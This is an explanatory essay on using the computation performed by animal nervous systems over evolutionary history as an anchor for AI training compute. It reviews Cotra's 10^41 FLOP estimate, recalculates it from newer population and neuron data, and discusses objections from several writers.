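# The Computation Performed by Evolution as a Benchmark for AI Training

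## Why forecasters turned to evolution to estimate AI training compute

Some forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive start from an estimate of how much computation animals' nervous systems performed over evolutionary history. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, and forecasters reason that measuring the computation involved would give at least a rough idea of how much is needed to train an AI system of similar ability. The best-known version is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. She estimated evolution's computation at about 10^41 operations.

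### Training and natural selection as searches

A modern AI model is usually a neural network, which consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky gives the example of a network that learns to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. Developers feed in a million labelled pictures, and after each one the training program changes the parameters slightly to make the network more likely to label similar pictures correctly. The usual way to find the right changes is gradient descent, which computes, for every parameter at once, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error.

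Training compute is the total arithmetic done to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. In a simple network, each parameter accounts for roughly one multiplication and one addition every time the network processes an input. A bigger network therefore requires more computation per example, and it generally needs more examples too.

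Computation can be measured as a total, in FLOP, or as a rate, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is a rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, which adds up to 10^24 FLOP over the roughly one billion seconds from birth to age 32. Much of the older literature gives only rates, and readers can easily compare a rate with a total by mistake.

Natural selection is also a search, though a cruder one. Offspring differ from their parents through mutation and the mixing of genes. Some leave more descendants than others, so their genomes become more common, and the cycle repeats. Natural selection has no counterpart to the gradient, so there is no calculation beforehand of which mutations would help. A mutation is tested only when animals that carry it survive and reproduce, or fail to.

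Programmers imitate this scheme in genetic algorithms, which score a population of candidate designs and breed new candidates from the best scorers. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that the scoring, or fitness evaluation, typically takes the most computation. To score a candidate for intelligence, a program would plausibly have to simulate how the candidate's brain develops, and then how it learns and thinks.

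Evolution involves two processes, one inside the other. The outer process is a search over generations, in which genomes change. The inner process is learning within a lifetime, in which an animal's brain changes with experience. All the learning in one lifetime is part of a single test in the outer search. Estimates of evolution's computation are so large because they add up the activity of every brain during every test. The changes to the genomes themselves would add very little to the total.

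### From an example to a number

Early versions of the argument did not estimate how much computation evolution performed. The roboticist Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, reasoned from the difficulty of design. To find the best assembly of many parts, the number of possibilities a designer has to examine usually grows exponentially with the number of parts. Working in stages avoids most of this effort, which then grows exponentially only with the size of each stage and linearly with the number of stages. Evolution also worked in stages, from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs. Moravec held that biology and technology face the same constraint, so anything evolution has built cannot be impossibly hard for people to design. Moravec also noted that octopuses and squid evolved large brains separately from vertebrates, from a shared ancestor that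 had little more than a primitive nerve net.

Moravec drew a comparison with flight, which people knew was possible from birds, bats and insects before any engineer managed it. The comparison is fair as evidence of possibility, but it is a poor guide to timing, since people had watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane.

Moravec's calculations estimated the speed of a brain. He estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations to million-pixel images every second. The PDP-10, a standard research computer of the time, took at least 160 seconds to perform one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec thought that electronics could close a gap of about that size in ten years. The computer scientist John McCarthy objected in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that there was no guarantee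 that the ideas then current in AI would reach human level, even with a billion times the processing power.

In his 1988 book, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and predicted strong AI around 2010, according to Yudkowsky (2021) in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a partly fictional dialogue. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, raised the figure to 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. These estimates are all rates, which indicate how fast a computer must be to run a brain-like program but not how much computation it would take to find that program. Yudkowsky objects more broadly that the computing power AI requires depends on how much its builders understand about cognition, and that nobody knows how one varies with the other.

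In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument from evolution in two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long. He concluded that, barring disasters or a decision to stop, there will be AI before long. The second premise rests on the idea that people should be faster than evolution because they have intelligence and forethought, which evolution lacks. Chalmers conceded that a critic could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to duplicate.

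This version has no number either, and Chalmers did not want one. He used "before long" to mean within centuries, and he thought hardware trends were a bad guide to the date because the main bottleneck was software. The argument also left open whether engineers would copy a brain neuron by neuron, evolve a population of programs, write a program by hand, or build a system that learns.

### The two forms of the argument

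Shulman and Bostrom noticed that leaving the method unspecified had obscured the difference between two arguments, which start the same way but then diverge. Both begin with the claim that evolution produced human intelligence and infer that intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce, which roughly means that it would not take extraordinary luck.

According to the argument from problem difficulty, if blind evolution can find intelligence without great luck, then building it is not extremely difficult for engineers, and they will probably do so before too long. This argument includes no quantity of computation. It depends mainly on the step from evolution to engineers, which Shulman and Bostrom found awkward to defend. That step relies on optimism about human ingenuity, which needs evidence from somewhere other than evolution. A person with enough of that optimism doesn't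 need the evidence from evolution, since clever engineers might solve even problems that evolution could not.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires much less ingenuity from engineers, because they repeat what evolution did. Its extra premise is that computers will before long be fast enough to run genetic algorithms that match, on a human timescale, the cumulative optimising power natural selection exerted in our past. To assess that premise, forecasters have to estimate both how much work evolution did and how much computers could do.

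Shulman and Bostrom cite an earlier, very rough estimate by Baum (2004) that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. They preferred to count neurons because fitness evaluation would take most of the computing. They concluded that a computer would have to run at between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s to simulate a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year. A year has roughly 3×10^7 seconds, so the total is between 3×10^38 and 3×10^51 FLOP. The range is so wide largely because nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail a simulation has to include.

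The fastest supercomputer of the day ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. Ordinary computers had recently been gaining an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds about fifteen orders of magnitude, just enough to reach the bottom of the range. Shulman and Bostrom did not think this refuted the argument, because an engineer could skip much of what natural selection does, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. They wrote that this might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude but found no good basis for choosing among these figures, so the premise, which depended on the size of the saving, remained unresolved.

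### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra instead asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI model with 2020 methods, meaning one with an impact on the world at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Since nobody had trained such a model, Cotra based six hypotheses on biological anchors, which are quantities measured in living things that could serve as starting points. Each hypothesis is a probability distribution spanning many orders of magnitude, and the table gives the medians.

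| Hypothesis | Biological starting point | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | Computation by one human brain while growing up, about 10^24 FLOP | About 10^27 FLOP after adjustment |
| Neural network, short horizon | Speed of the human brain; each trial lasts seconds to minutes | About 10^31 FLOP |
| Genome anchor | Speed of the human brain; as many parameters as the genome has bytes | About 3×10^33 FLOP |
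| Neural network, medium horizon | Speed of the human brain; each trial lasts minutes to days | About 3×10^34 FLOP |
| Neural network, long horizon | Speed of the human brain; each trial lasts hours to decades | About 10^38 FLOP |
| Evolution anchor | Computation by all animal nervous systems since neurons appeared | About 10^41 FLOP |

Cotra derived the three neural network hypotheses by multiplying the operations that a model performs per second of experience, the number of seconds in one trial, and the number of trials. The central value for operations per second is 10^16, ten times the estimate for the brain, to allow for human designs being less efficient. The number of trials grows with the number of parameters, but somewhat less than proportionally. The length of a trial, which Cotra called the effective horizon, is the time it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model.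 This is almost immediate for predicting the next word, but might take months or years for the ability to master a new profession. This difference alone accounts for the seven orders of magnitude between the short and the long horizon.

The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters, about 7.5×10^8, on the reasoning that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than directly over brain connections. The lifetime anchor doesn't use the formula and starts from an estimate of total computation. Cotra raised that total about a thousandfold, partly because AI models need much more experience than people do. The language model GPT-3, for example, trained on text that would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read. Cotra then moved the median to about 10^28 because companies had already trained fairly large models without a transformative result.

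The evolution anchor's total is also calculated directly, by multiplying about 10^16 seconds of animal life by about 10^25 FLOP/s. It rests on the pessimistic assumption that human-designed algorithms are no better than natural selection starting over from a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells.

When Ajeya Cotra announced the draft in September 2020, she described its quantitative estimates as "very much in flux". Combined with projections of hardware prices and spending, they gave about even odds of transformative AI by 2055, according to Karnofsky's summary. The projections have not held up well. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, reports a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that Cotra had underestimated the annual growth of effective compute, which accounts for both better algorithms and more hardware. This error concerns the supply of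 compute, so it leaves open whether 10^41 FLOP was a sensible guess at how much training requires.

### Proof, ceiling and central estimate

These writers use evolution for different purposes. Moravec and Chalmers treat it as proof that a search can find intelligence. That proof holds whether evolution performed 10^30 operations or 10^60, so it cannot be used to estimate when AI will arrive or how much computation training it will take. It also does not guarantee that a second search of the same size would succeed.

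Other forecasters treat 10^41 FLOP as a ceiling, an amount that would be enough but is probably more than necessary. Cotra put about 90% probability on the evolution anchor's compute, or less, being sufficient. Karnofsky calls the evolution analysis "very conservative" because machine learning can progress much faster than the trial and error of natural selection. His follow-up, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, recommends Cotra's whole method as a way of setting limits. The ceiling is wrong only if the count is too low, which could happen because the count omits something that selection relied on, or because Earth was lucky and most repeats of the search would fail.

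Cotra also used 10^41 FLOP as a central estimate, the median of one of six hypotheses, which received about a tenth of the total weight. A central estimate can mislead by being too high or too low. Cotra doubted that evolution was the best anchor and saw fairly simple ways to improve on it, such as smaller populations and cleaner tests of ability. Cotra nevertheless left the median unchanged, partly to make up for biological computation that the count might have missed, and called this adjustment "an easy fudge". A central estimate also depends on how human methods compare with natural selection. If gradient descent turned out to be a million times more efficient, the best guess would drop to 10^35 FLOP, but 10^41 would still be an upper bound.

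## How the figure of 10^41 operations is calculated

Cotra's total multiplies the time since the first animals with neurons by the rate at which all animals alive at a typical moment compute. That rate is itself the product of a population and a figure for one animal:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

### Cotra's three inputs

Almost all animals have neurons, so Cotra counted from when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9×10^16 seconds, which she rounded down to 10^16. She later describes the same period as about a billion years, or 3.2×10^16 seconds. Neither discrepancy matters much, because the estimate is meant only to give the right power of ten.

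The population figure is the number of nematodes, tiny roundworms that live in soil and on the sea floor. Cotra took it from Reducing Suffering's *how many wild animals are there*, a web page of population estimates that gives a range of 10^20 to 10^22 nematodes. The land estimate there multiplies 10^5 to 10^8 worms per square metre by about 10^14 square metres of biologically productive ground. The sea is simply assumed to hold a comparable number. Cotra used 10^21, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale.

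The third input comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode about a millimetre long. It has 302 neurons and, by the count Cotra cites, about 7,500 synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals to one another. Cotra assigned each worm 10^4 FLOP/s, or roughly one operation per synapse per second. She used much the same ratio for larger brains, assigning 10^12 FLOP/s to a mouse, which has about 10^12 synapses, and 10^15 FLOP/s to a human, who has 10^14 to 10^15. She noted that the mouse figure assumes mouse neurons fire about as often as human ones. The nematode figure needs the same assumption, though nematodes differ from humans far more than mice do.

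Cotra chose a worm to represent all of animal history after comparing nematodes with people. Nematodes together perform about 10^25 FLOP/s, and seven billion people perform nearly as much, about 7×10^24. But there were far fewer people for almost all of the past, whereas the number of very small animals has probably stayed about the same. She concluded that the "average ancestor" was tiny. ("Ancestor" is used loosely here, since the count covers every animal alive at the time and most of them left no human descendants.) The comparison leaves out an important group, the animals between a worm and a person, including insects and fish.

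Later in her report, Cotra uses a slightly different rate, 3×10^24 FLOP/s, which also comes to 10^41 FLOP over a billion years. Some retellings give her figure as 10^45, which is ten thousand times too high. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, list 10^45 as a separate estimate by Ege Erdil, who started from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun rather than counting neurons.

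### The spread around the median

Cotra wrote that the evolution anchor was the hypothesis she had "spent the least time thinking about" and that more research could easily improve the inputs. She therefore put a very wide probability distribution around 10^41, and built this distribution in two steps.

Cotra first gave separate ranges to the length of the period, the computation in a nematode's nervous system and the average population. She also included a range for how much better or worse artificial architectures might be than brains. She then multiplied the result by a second distribution with a median of zero orders of magnitude, which keeps the centre at the biological count, a standard deviation of about five, and a skew to the left. If the distribution were symmetrical, a standard deviation of five would place about two-thirds of the probability between 10^36 and 10^46 FLOP. The left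 skew makes the probability fall slowly towards smaller amounts of computation. She gave the lifetime anchor a long upper tail instead, because she thought one human lifetime of computation was more likely to be too little than too much.

Cotra based the spread of five orders of magnitude on her beliefs about progress in algorithms. It reflects how far the computation needed to train an AI model might differ from the computation evolution used, not uncertainty about how many worms there were. It is also much larger than the uncertainty about the biology. When independent quantities are multiplied, the variances of their logarithms add up, so if the biological count had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the combined standard deviation would be √(5² + 1²), or about 5.1 orders of magnitude. Knowing exactly how many animals ever lived would therefore barely narrow Cotra's distribution,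 though it could still move the centre.

Cotra didn't lower the centre of the distribution, partly to make up for biological computation she might have missed. Lowering it by several orders of magnitude would also have put the evolution anchor below the long-horizon neural network hypothesis, which has a median of 10^38 FLOP, even though the evolution anchor is supposed to represent the more pessimistic view of human optimisation methods. She also expected some machine learning researchers to argue that training would take more computation than evolution did, and although she disagreed, she wanted the distribution to allow for that possibility.

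### Shulman and Bostrom's count of neurons

Eight years earlier, Shulman and Bostrom had estimated the same quantity from insects. They multiplied a 1952 figure of 10^19 insects alive at once by about 10^5, the number of neurons in a fruit fly's brain, to get 10^24 neurons. They knew this was generous, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. They then raised the total to 10^25 to cover small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals. Humans add little to the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 of them with under 10^11 neurons each, or fewer than 10^18 neurons in all.

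The next step is to decide how much arithmetic it takes to simulate one neuron for one second. Shulman and Bostrom gave figures for several kinds of model. A very simple neuron model needs about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, needs 1.2 million FLOP/s. A model that divides each neuron into many compartments needs three or four orders of magnitude more than that, and one that treats whole groups of neurons as a unit needs two or three orders of magnitude less than the simple model.

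Replaying a billion years of evolution in one year then multiplies the rate by 10^9, which gives their range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The table shows the calculation for 10^25 neurons and converts each speed into a total number of operations to compare with Cotra's.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP/s) | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as one unit | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3×10^41 to 3×10^42 |
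| Very simple neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3×10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2×10^6 | 10^40 | 4×10^47 |
| Many compartments per neuron | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4×10^50 to 4×10^51 |

The top of the range matches the published 10^44 FLOP/s, but Shulman and Bostrom's own inputs give a bottom of 10^34 FLOP/s, a thousand times the published 10^31. To reach 10^31, they would have needed either 10^22 neurons or a neuron model that performs one operation every thousand seconds. Subtracting the three orders of magnitude for grouped neurons twice would also produce 10^31, but this explanation is only a guess.

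The correction raises the lowest total from 3×10^38 to 3×10^41 FLOP, so Cotra's figure moves from the lower part of Shulman and Bostrom's range to just below it. At the pace of hardware progress they assumed, the wait for a fast enough computer grows from about 100 years to about 120. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that a century of progress at that pace would not close the gap, which fits the corrected figure better than the published one.

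Cotra's total is close to the corrected minimum partly by coincidence. Her 10^21 worms have about 3×10^23 neurons, some thirty times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom counted, but she allowed about 33 FLOP/s for each neuron, while their least demanding model allows only one. The two differences cancel, so both methods give 10^25 FLOP/s.

### A recount with newer data

Several of the inputs are now better known than they were in 2012 or 2020. A 2019 census, summarised in *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios* by van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther, found 4.4×10^20 nematodes in the world's surface soils. *How many neurons are there?*, on Eukaryote Writes Blog, estimates that about 9×10^19 small animals, mostly nematodes, live on the sea floor, based on a survey of how their density changes with depth. Together these come to about 5×10^20. A broader 2018 census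 by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, whose results Reducing Suffering reproduces, gives 10^21 nematodes in total. Cotra's population figure is therefore within a factor of about two of both totals, although nematodes in deep soil and parasitic worms are still poorly counted.

The insect figure has held up less well. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) combined about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites and estimated that the soil contains 10^19 arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and mites, with an uncertainty of about a factor of two either way. This matches the number Shulman and Bostrom used for insects, but more than 95% of these arthropods are mites and springtails, tiny relatives of spiders and insects respectively. Ants number only about 5×10^16. A separate census, *Globally invariant metabolism but density-diversity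 mismatch in springtails*, found about 2×10^18 springtails, close to the 3×10^18 that Rosenberg and colleagues estimated.

Neuroscientists have also mapped the fruit fly's brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) traces 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them, and estimates that the whole brain has about 130 million synapses. An independent count, described in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Fruit Flies and Mosquitos Are ‘Brainier’ Than Most People Suspect*, found about 199,000 cells, about 90% of them neurons. The brain is therefore slightly bigger than Shulman and Bostrom assumed.

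At one FLOP per synapse per second, a fly's traced connections alone perform 5×10^7 FLOP/s. If all 10^19 soil arthropods had brains like this, they would perform about 5×10^26 FLOP/s, fifty times as much as Cotra's nematodes, and the total for evolution would rise to about 10^43 FLOP. This is too high, because the census shows that very few of the animals are nearly as big as a fly. Eukaryote Writes Blog allowed for this by treating 1 to 5% of land arthropods as flies and the rest as springtails.

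The weight of the larger animals provides a rough check on that percentage. Soil arthropods other than mites and springtails have a combined dry mass of about 160 million tonnes, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, and the average soil ant weighs 0.84 milligrams. If these arthropods weigh about as much as an ant on average, there are about 2×10^17 of them, or 2% of the total. Arthropods that live above ground would add roughly another 6×10^16 by the same reasoning, though field data on them are scarce.

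The computation done by small arthropods is harder to estimate because nobody has counted the neurons in a springtail. Eukaryote Writes Blog estimates 5,800 by scaling down a fruit fly by body size. The number of synapses is also not proportional to the number of neurons. Dorkenwald and colleagues cite about 10^4 synapses for the 300 neurons of *C. elegans* and 5×10^5 for the 3,000 neurons of a newly hatched fly larva, or 33 and 170 synapses per neuron. The adult fly has about 930 per neuron. At the lowest and highest of these ratios, a springtail would have between 2×10^5 and 5×10^6 synapses.

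Fish are fewer but have far larger brains. A zebrafish has about 5 million neurons. Estimates of the number of fish range from 10^15, the 2018 census figure, to about 3×10^16, which assumes that zebrafish-sized animals make up nearly all of the ocean's fish biomass. The table's synapse count for fish is based on a guess that a fish neuron has about as many synapses as a fly neuron. Marine arthropods are mainly copepods, tiny crustaceans with perhaps 700 neurons each, for which the table uses a range of 33 to 170 synapses per neuron.

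| Group | Alive at one time | FLOP/s each | FLOP/s for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 5×10^20 to 10^21 | 10^4 | 5×10^24 to 10^25 |
| Mites and springtails | 10^19 | 2×10^5 to 5×10^6 | 2×10^24 to 5×10^25 |
| Larger land arthropods | 10^17 to 5×10^17 | 5×10^7 to 1.3×10^8 | 5×10^24 to 7×10^25 |
| Marine arthropods | 8×10^18 to 10^20 | 2×10^4 to 10^5 | 2×10^23 to 10^25 |
| Fish | 10^15 to 3×10^16 | 5×10^9 | 5×10^24 to 10^26 |
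| Humans before agriculture | under 10^7 | 10^15 | under 10^22 |

Other very small animals add little to the total. Rotifers, for example, may be about as numerous as land arthropods, but BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in the central nervous system of small free-living metazoans* lists them as having fewer than 300 neurons. Ten quintillion (10^19) animals with nervous systems like a nematode's would add only about 10^23 FLOP/s.

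Nematodes are by far the most numerous animals in the table, but they account for somewhere between 2% and 45% of the computation, depending on which ends of the ranges are right. Cotra missed this by comparing worms with people, since much of the computation happens in animals of intermediate size, which have far more synapses than a worm and are far more common than people.

Calculating a total from these rates requires a duration for each group of animals. Nematodes and marine arthropods can be counted for the full 600 million years, as in Cotra's calculation. Eukaryote Writes Blog dates the first insects to 470 million years ago and starts its count of fish 360 million years ago, by which time predatory fish had diversified. Using these durations and assuming that populations were always the size they are today, evolution's total is between 3×10^41 and 4×10^42 FLOP, or roughly 3 to 40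 times Cotra's figure.

Estimates of past populations are the weakest part of this recount, as they are of Cotra's, because fossils give little evidence of how many worms or springtails were alive at once. Eukaryote Writes Blog estimated the total in two ways. The first multiplied the low estimate of today's neurons by the time since insects evolved. The second scaled the number of neurons with a reconstruction of how much multicellular life the Earth supported in each period since 540 million years ago. The results were 1×10^32 and 7×10^32 neuron-years, where a neuron-year is one neuron alive for one year. At Cotra's 33 FLOP/s per neuron, this is 1×10^41 to 7×10^41 FLOP, very close to her total. The recount is not wholly independent of Cotra's estimate, since Paul Christiano, who commissioned it, was also a technical adviser on her report. However, it included insects and fish, which hers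 did not.

### Which input moves the total most

The figure is a product, so a tenfold change in any input changes the result tenfold, and the least certain inputs matter most. Duration adds little uncertainty because 470 million and a billion years differ by only about a factor of two. Estimates of the nematode population once spanned two orders of magnitude but now span much less. Including other animals raises the total by up to 40 times, mainly because of uncertainty about fish and about how many synapses small arthropods have.

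The amount of computation needed to simulate a neuron affects the total far more than all of these factors. The neuron-years above are equivalent to between 3×10^39 and 2×10^40 seconds of activity by a single neuron. If simulating a neuron takes one FLOP per second, the lower figure gives 3×10^39 FLOP for the whole of evolution. With Hodgkin–Huxley neurons the total is about 4×10^45 to 3×10^46 FLOP, and with the most detailed models in Shulman and Bostrom's list it approaches 3×10^50. The choice of neuron model accounts for ten of the eleven orders of magnitude between the extremes, and the biological estimates account for less than one. Simulating the animals' bodies and surroundings would take further computation, which these totals leave out, and a search more efficient than natural selection would take less.

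Cotra's figure is fairly secure as an estimate of how many operations animals' nervous systems performed, if each synapse counts as about one operation per second. Newer data suggest a somewhat higher number, perhaps 10^42, but the difference is small compared with the five orders of magnitude she allowed for. The figure is much less secure if an AI system would have to reproduce what happens inside a neuron, and counting animals more accurately can't settle whether it would.

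## What evolution was optimising: the brain state or the genome

Cotra assumes that the activity of nervous systems is the right thing to count. The blogger meanderingmoose disputes this in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, arguing that natural selection improves genomes, not nervous systems. If the objection is right, Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP measures only one of many processes that occurred while genomes improved, and forecasters have no good reason to single it out.

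### The objection

Meanderingmoose starts with the lifetime anchor, where counting neural operations makes sense. This anchor treats a newborn's brain as an untrained model and experience as its training. The brain's own operations improve its state, and on average each one leaves the brain slightly more intelligent, as each training step does for an AI model. The heart and gut keep the child alive but don't push the brain towards intelligence, so neural operations have what meanderingmoose calls a "privileged position". The argument depends on newborns having very little built-in intelligence, which meanderingmoose acknowledges is a significant assumption.

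The evolution anchor instead assumes that most of the optimisation happened before birth, as evolution found a good initial structure for the brain and a good rule for updating it. DNA specifies both, so evolution was optimising the DNA sequence. An animal that learns where to find food doesn't pass that knowledge on in its genes, and the knowledge disappears when the animal dies. Learning can change later genomes only by affecting how many offspring the animal leaves, which also depends on things like the strength of its heart and the weather.

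Neural operations therefore have no special status. Meanderingmoose concludes that evolution's computation includes everything that happens in all organisms and their surroundings, and estimates the total at 10^70 FLOP by counting atoms. Ahuja and Schmidt correct this figure to 10^60.

### Neural activity as the cost of a test

The biology in this argument is sound. The weak step is the inference that, because neural operations do not improve the genome, there is no special reason to count them. AI training also includes a lot of arithmetic that improves nothing directly.

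Training a neural network begins with a forward pass, which runs the network on an example and takes about two operations per parameter. A backward pass then finds how each parameter affected the error, which takes about four more. In a large language model, the program typically does this for a batch of around a million words or word fragments before it changes any parameters, and the change takes perhaps ten operations per parameter. The step that improves the model is therefore about two millionths of the total computation. Developers count the rest because they need it to work out what to change.

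Natural selection similarly separates changing genomes from testing them. Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons because a programmer repeating the search would have to run every candidate brain to see how well it did, even if none of that activity left a lasting trace.

The lifetime anchor needs the same defence. Many of the signals that cross a child's synapses are for seeing, moving or breathing, and they change the brain little or not at all. Cotra's figure of 10^24 FLOP includes them anyway, so the two anchors differ less sharply than meanderingmoose suggests.

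The comparison with a forward pass justifies counting whatever a program must compute to score a candidate. This includes more than neurons, because an animal's survival depends on its body and surroundings as well as its brain. Still, the brain is the design under test, which is a reason to treat it differently. An engineer can replace a worm's gut with a simple energy meter and still test the same brain, but replacing the brain with something that takes less computation would change the design. The body and surroundings are more like test equipment, which engineers can simplify as long as the test still rewards intelligence.

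The objection succeeds against one reading of the evolution anchor, in which each neural operation since the first animals was a training step. That reading implies that improvement accumulated steadily over 10^41 FLOP, but each worm started again from its genes. The objection leaves open how much computation a repeat of evolution would need. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that critics of the anchor rarely separate the computation evolution used from the computation people would need to simulate something like it with modern tools. Meanderingmoose's total is an estimate of what evolution used, and meanderingmoose sees little reason to think that AI developers will need that much, since they have human brains to learn from.

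### The number of tests and the cost of each

If neural activity is the computation needed to test genomes, the total is the number of tests multiplied by the computation per test. A nematode like *C. elegans* lives for about two weeks, or roughly 10^6 seconds. At Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s, one worm's life takes 10^10 FLOP, so her total of 10^41 FLOP is enough for 10^31 worm lives, but only 10^17 human lives up to the age of 32.

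*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* also works from numbers of individuals, but assumes far fewer tests of much larger brains. It gives three scenarios, each spanning four orders of magnitude.

| Scenario | Generations | Individuals per generation | Tests | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent human history | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^7 | 10^31 to 10^35 |
| Evolution of *Homo sapiens* | 10^5 | 10^6 | 10^11 | 10^35 to 10^39 |
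| Evolution of mammals | 10^6 | 10^9 | 10^15 | 10^39 to 10^43 |

Dividing the totals by the number of tests gives 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP per individual in every row. Cotra's raw figure for one human lifetime is at the bottom of that range, and her adjusted figure is about 10^27.

The mammal scenario is centred on 10^41 FLOP, the same as Cotra's total, but it has 10^16 times fewer tests than her worm-based estimate. The same amount of computation can therefore describe two very different searches, and which one a repeat of evolution would resemble depends on when the difficult parts of the design evolved. If the main principles of learning evolved in tiny animals, a program could find them with tests that need little computation. If some of the principles only make a difference in a large brain that learns for years, worm-sized tests would not reveal them, however many were run, and 10^41 FLOP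 would allow far fewer of the longer tests on large brains that would.

### The genome as the code of a learning algorithm

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that AI developers won't have to repeat evolution, even if doing so would take 10^41 FLOP. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) Byrnes describes natural selection as an outer algorithm that edits an inner algorithm, the brain. In his preferred comparison, the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write to train a model, learning within a lifetime corresponds to running that code, and an adult's thought and behaviour correspond to the trained model. The comparison leaves out evolution because engineers, rather than natural selection, write the inner algorithm.

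Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's picture of the brain in more detail. A learning subsystem starts out much like a network with random parameters and learns from experience, while a mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies the goals and rewards that shape the learning. On this picture, the genome would provide both a learning algorithm and something like the reward signal a programmer chooses.

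Byrnes mainly argues that automated search is worth using to find algorithms that are very complicated but take little compute to run. A search can test an image classifier millions of times, and people could hardly write one by hand because it has to reflect the complexity of the things in the pictures. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run but rest on fairly simple principles. People invented nearly all the ones in use, and automated search has mostly just tuned their settings.

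Copying evolution would mean starting a learner from scratch, letting it learn until its ability is clear, editing its code and starting again. Byrnes expects each round to take at least weeks or months, and quite possibly more than a year. At that pace, the search over code would gain only dozens of bits over a project, too few to invent a learning algorithm. He thinks programmers would inspect each result and form hypotheses instead of waiting for the search.

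This is a good argument about what developers will choose to do, but it does not show that 10^41 FLOP would be too little for an automated search. Evolution's rounds were also slow, and it compensated by testing enormous numbers of animals at once. A developer with enough computers could do the same. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt 10^41 as a central estimate, but not as an upper bound.

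In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes considers what would follow if human intelligence depended on a learning algorithm that people could understand but had not yet discovered, a premise he does not fully believe. If so, 10^24 FLOP would be more than enough for training, because running an algorithm directly takes less computation than simulating the neurons that carry it out. For example, one line of code that computes a sine wave could replace a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight, partly because companies could already afford that much computation and had not produced transformative AI. Byrnes replies that companies could not have run the algorithm because nobody has discovered it.

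Cotra's weighting makes little allowance for a discovery that would sharply reduce the computation needed. On Byrnes's reading, researchers do the work that evolution did, and FLOP doesn't measure how hard they will find it. His estimate is low because it covers only the training run and leaves out the invention of the method.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador disagrees with Byrnes about how much animals learn. In his view, AI relies mainly on learning, while animals rely mainly on innate wiring, which the genome stores in compressed form. He notes that a person who labelled one object every second for a year would see only about 3×10^7 labelled examples. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where Zador works, reports that he and his colleagues built an algorithm that compresses a network much as a genome might. Without further training, it recognised images almost as well as leading AI systems.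 The experiment shows that compressed instructions can contain a skill, but not that animals get most of their skills from their genomes. If Zador is right, a genome is more like a compressed copy of a trained model than the code for training one, which makes it more reasonable to compare evolution with training.

### Learning that dies and learning that lasts

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) compares how often brains and genomes are updated. Pope, an AI researcher, was arguing about whether AI abilities will jump suddenly, but the comparison also bears on how evolution used its computation. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a human generation lasts 20 years, or about 6×10^8 seconds. One person's brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to update the species' genes once. In most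 animals, all of the brain's updates are lost at death.

Human culture is a third store of information, alongside genomes and brains. Each generation teaches part of what it knows to the next, which builds on it. Pope supposes that only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives this way. That would still be equivalent to about 120,000 lasting updates per generation, so culture would advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

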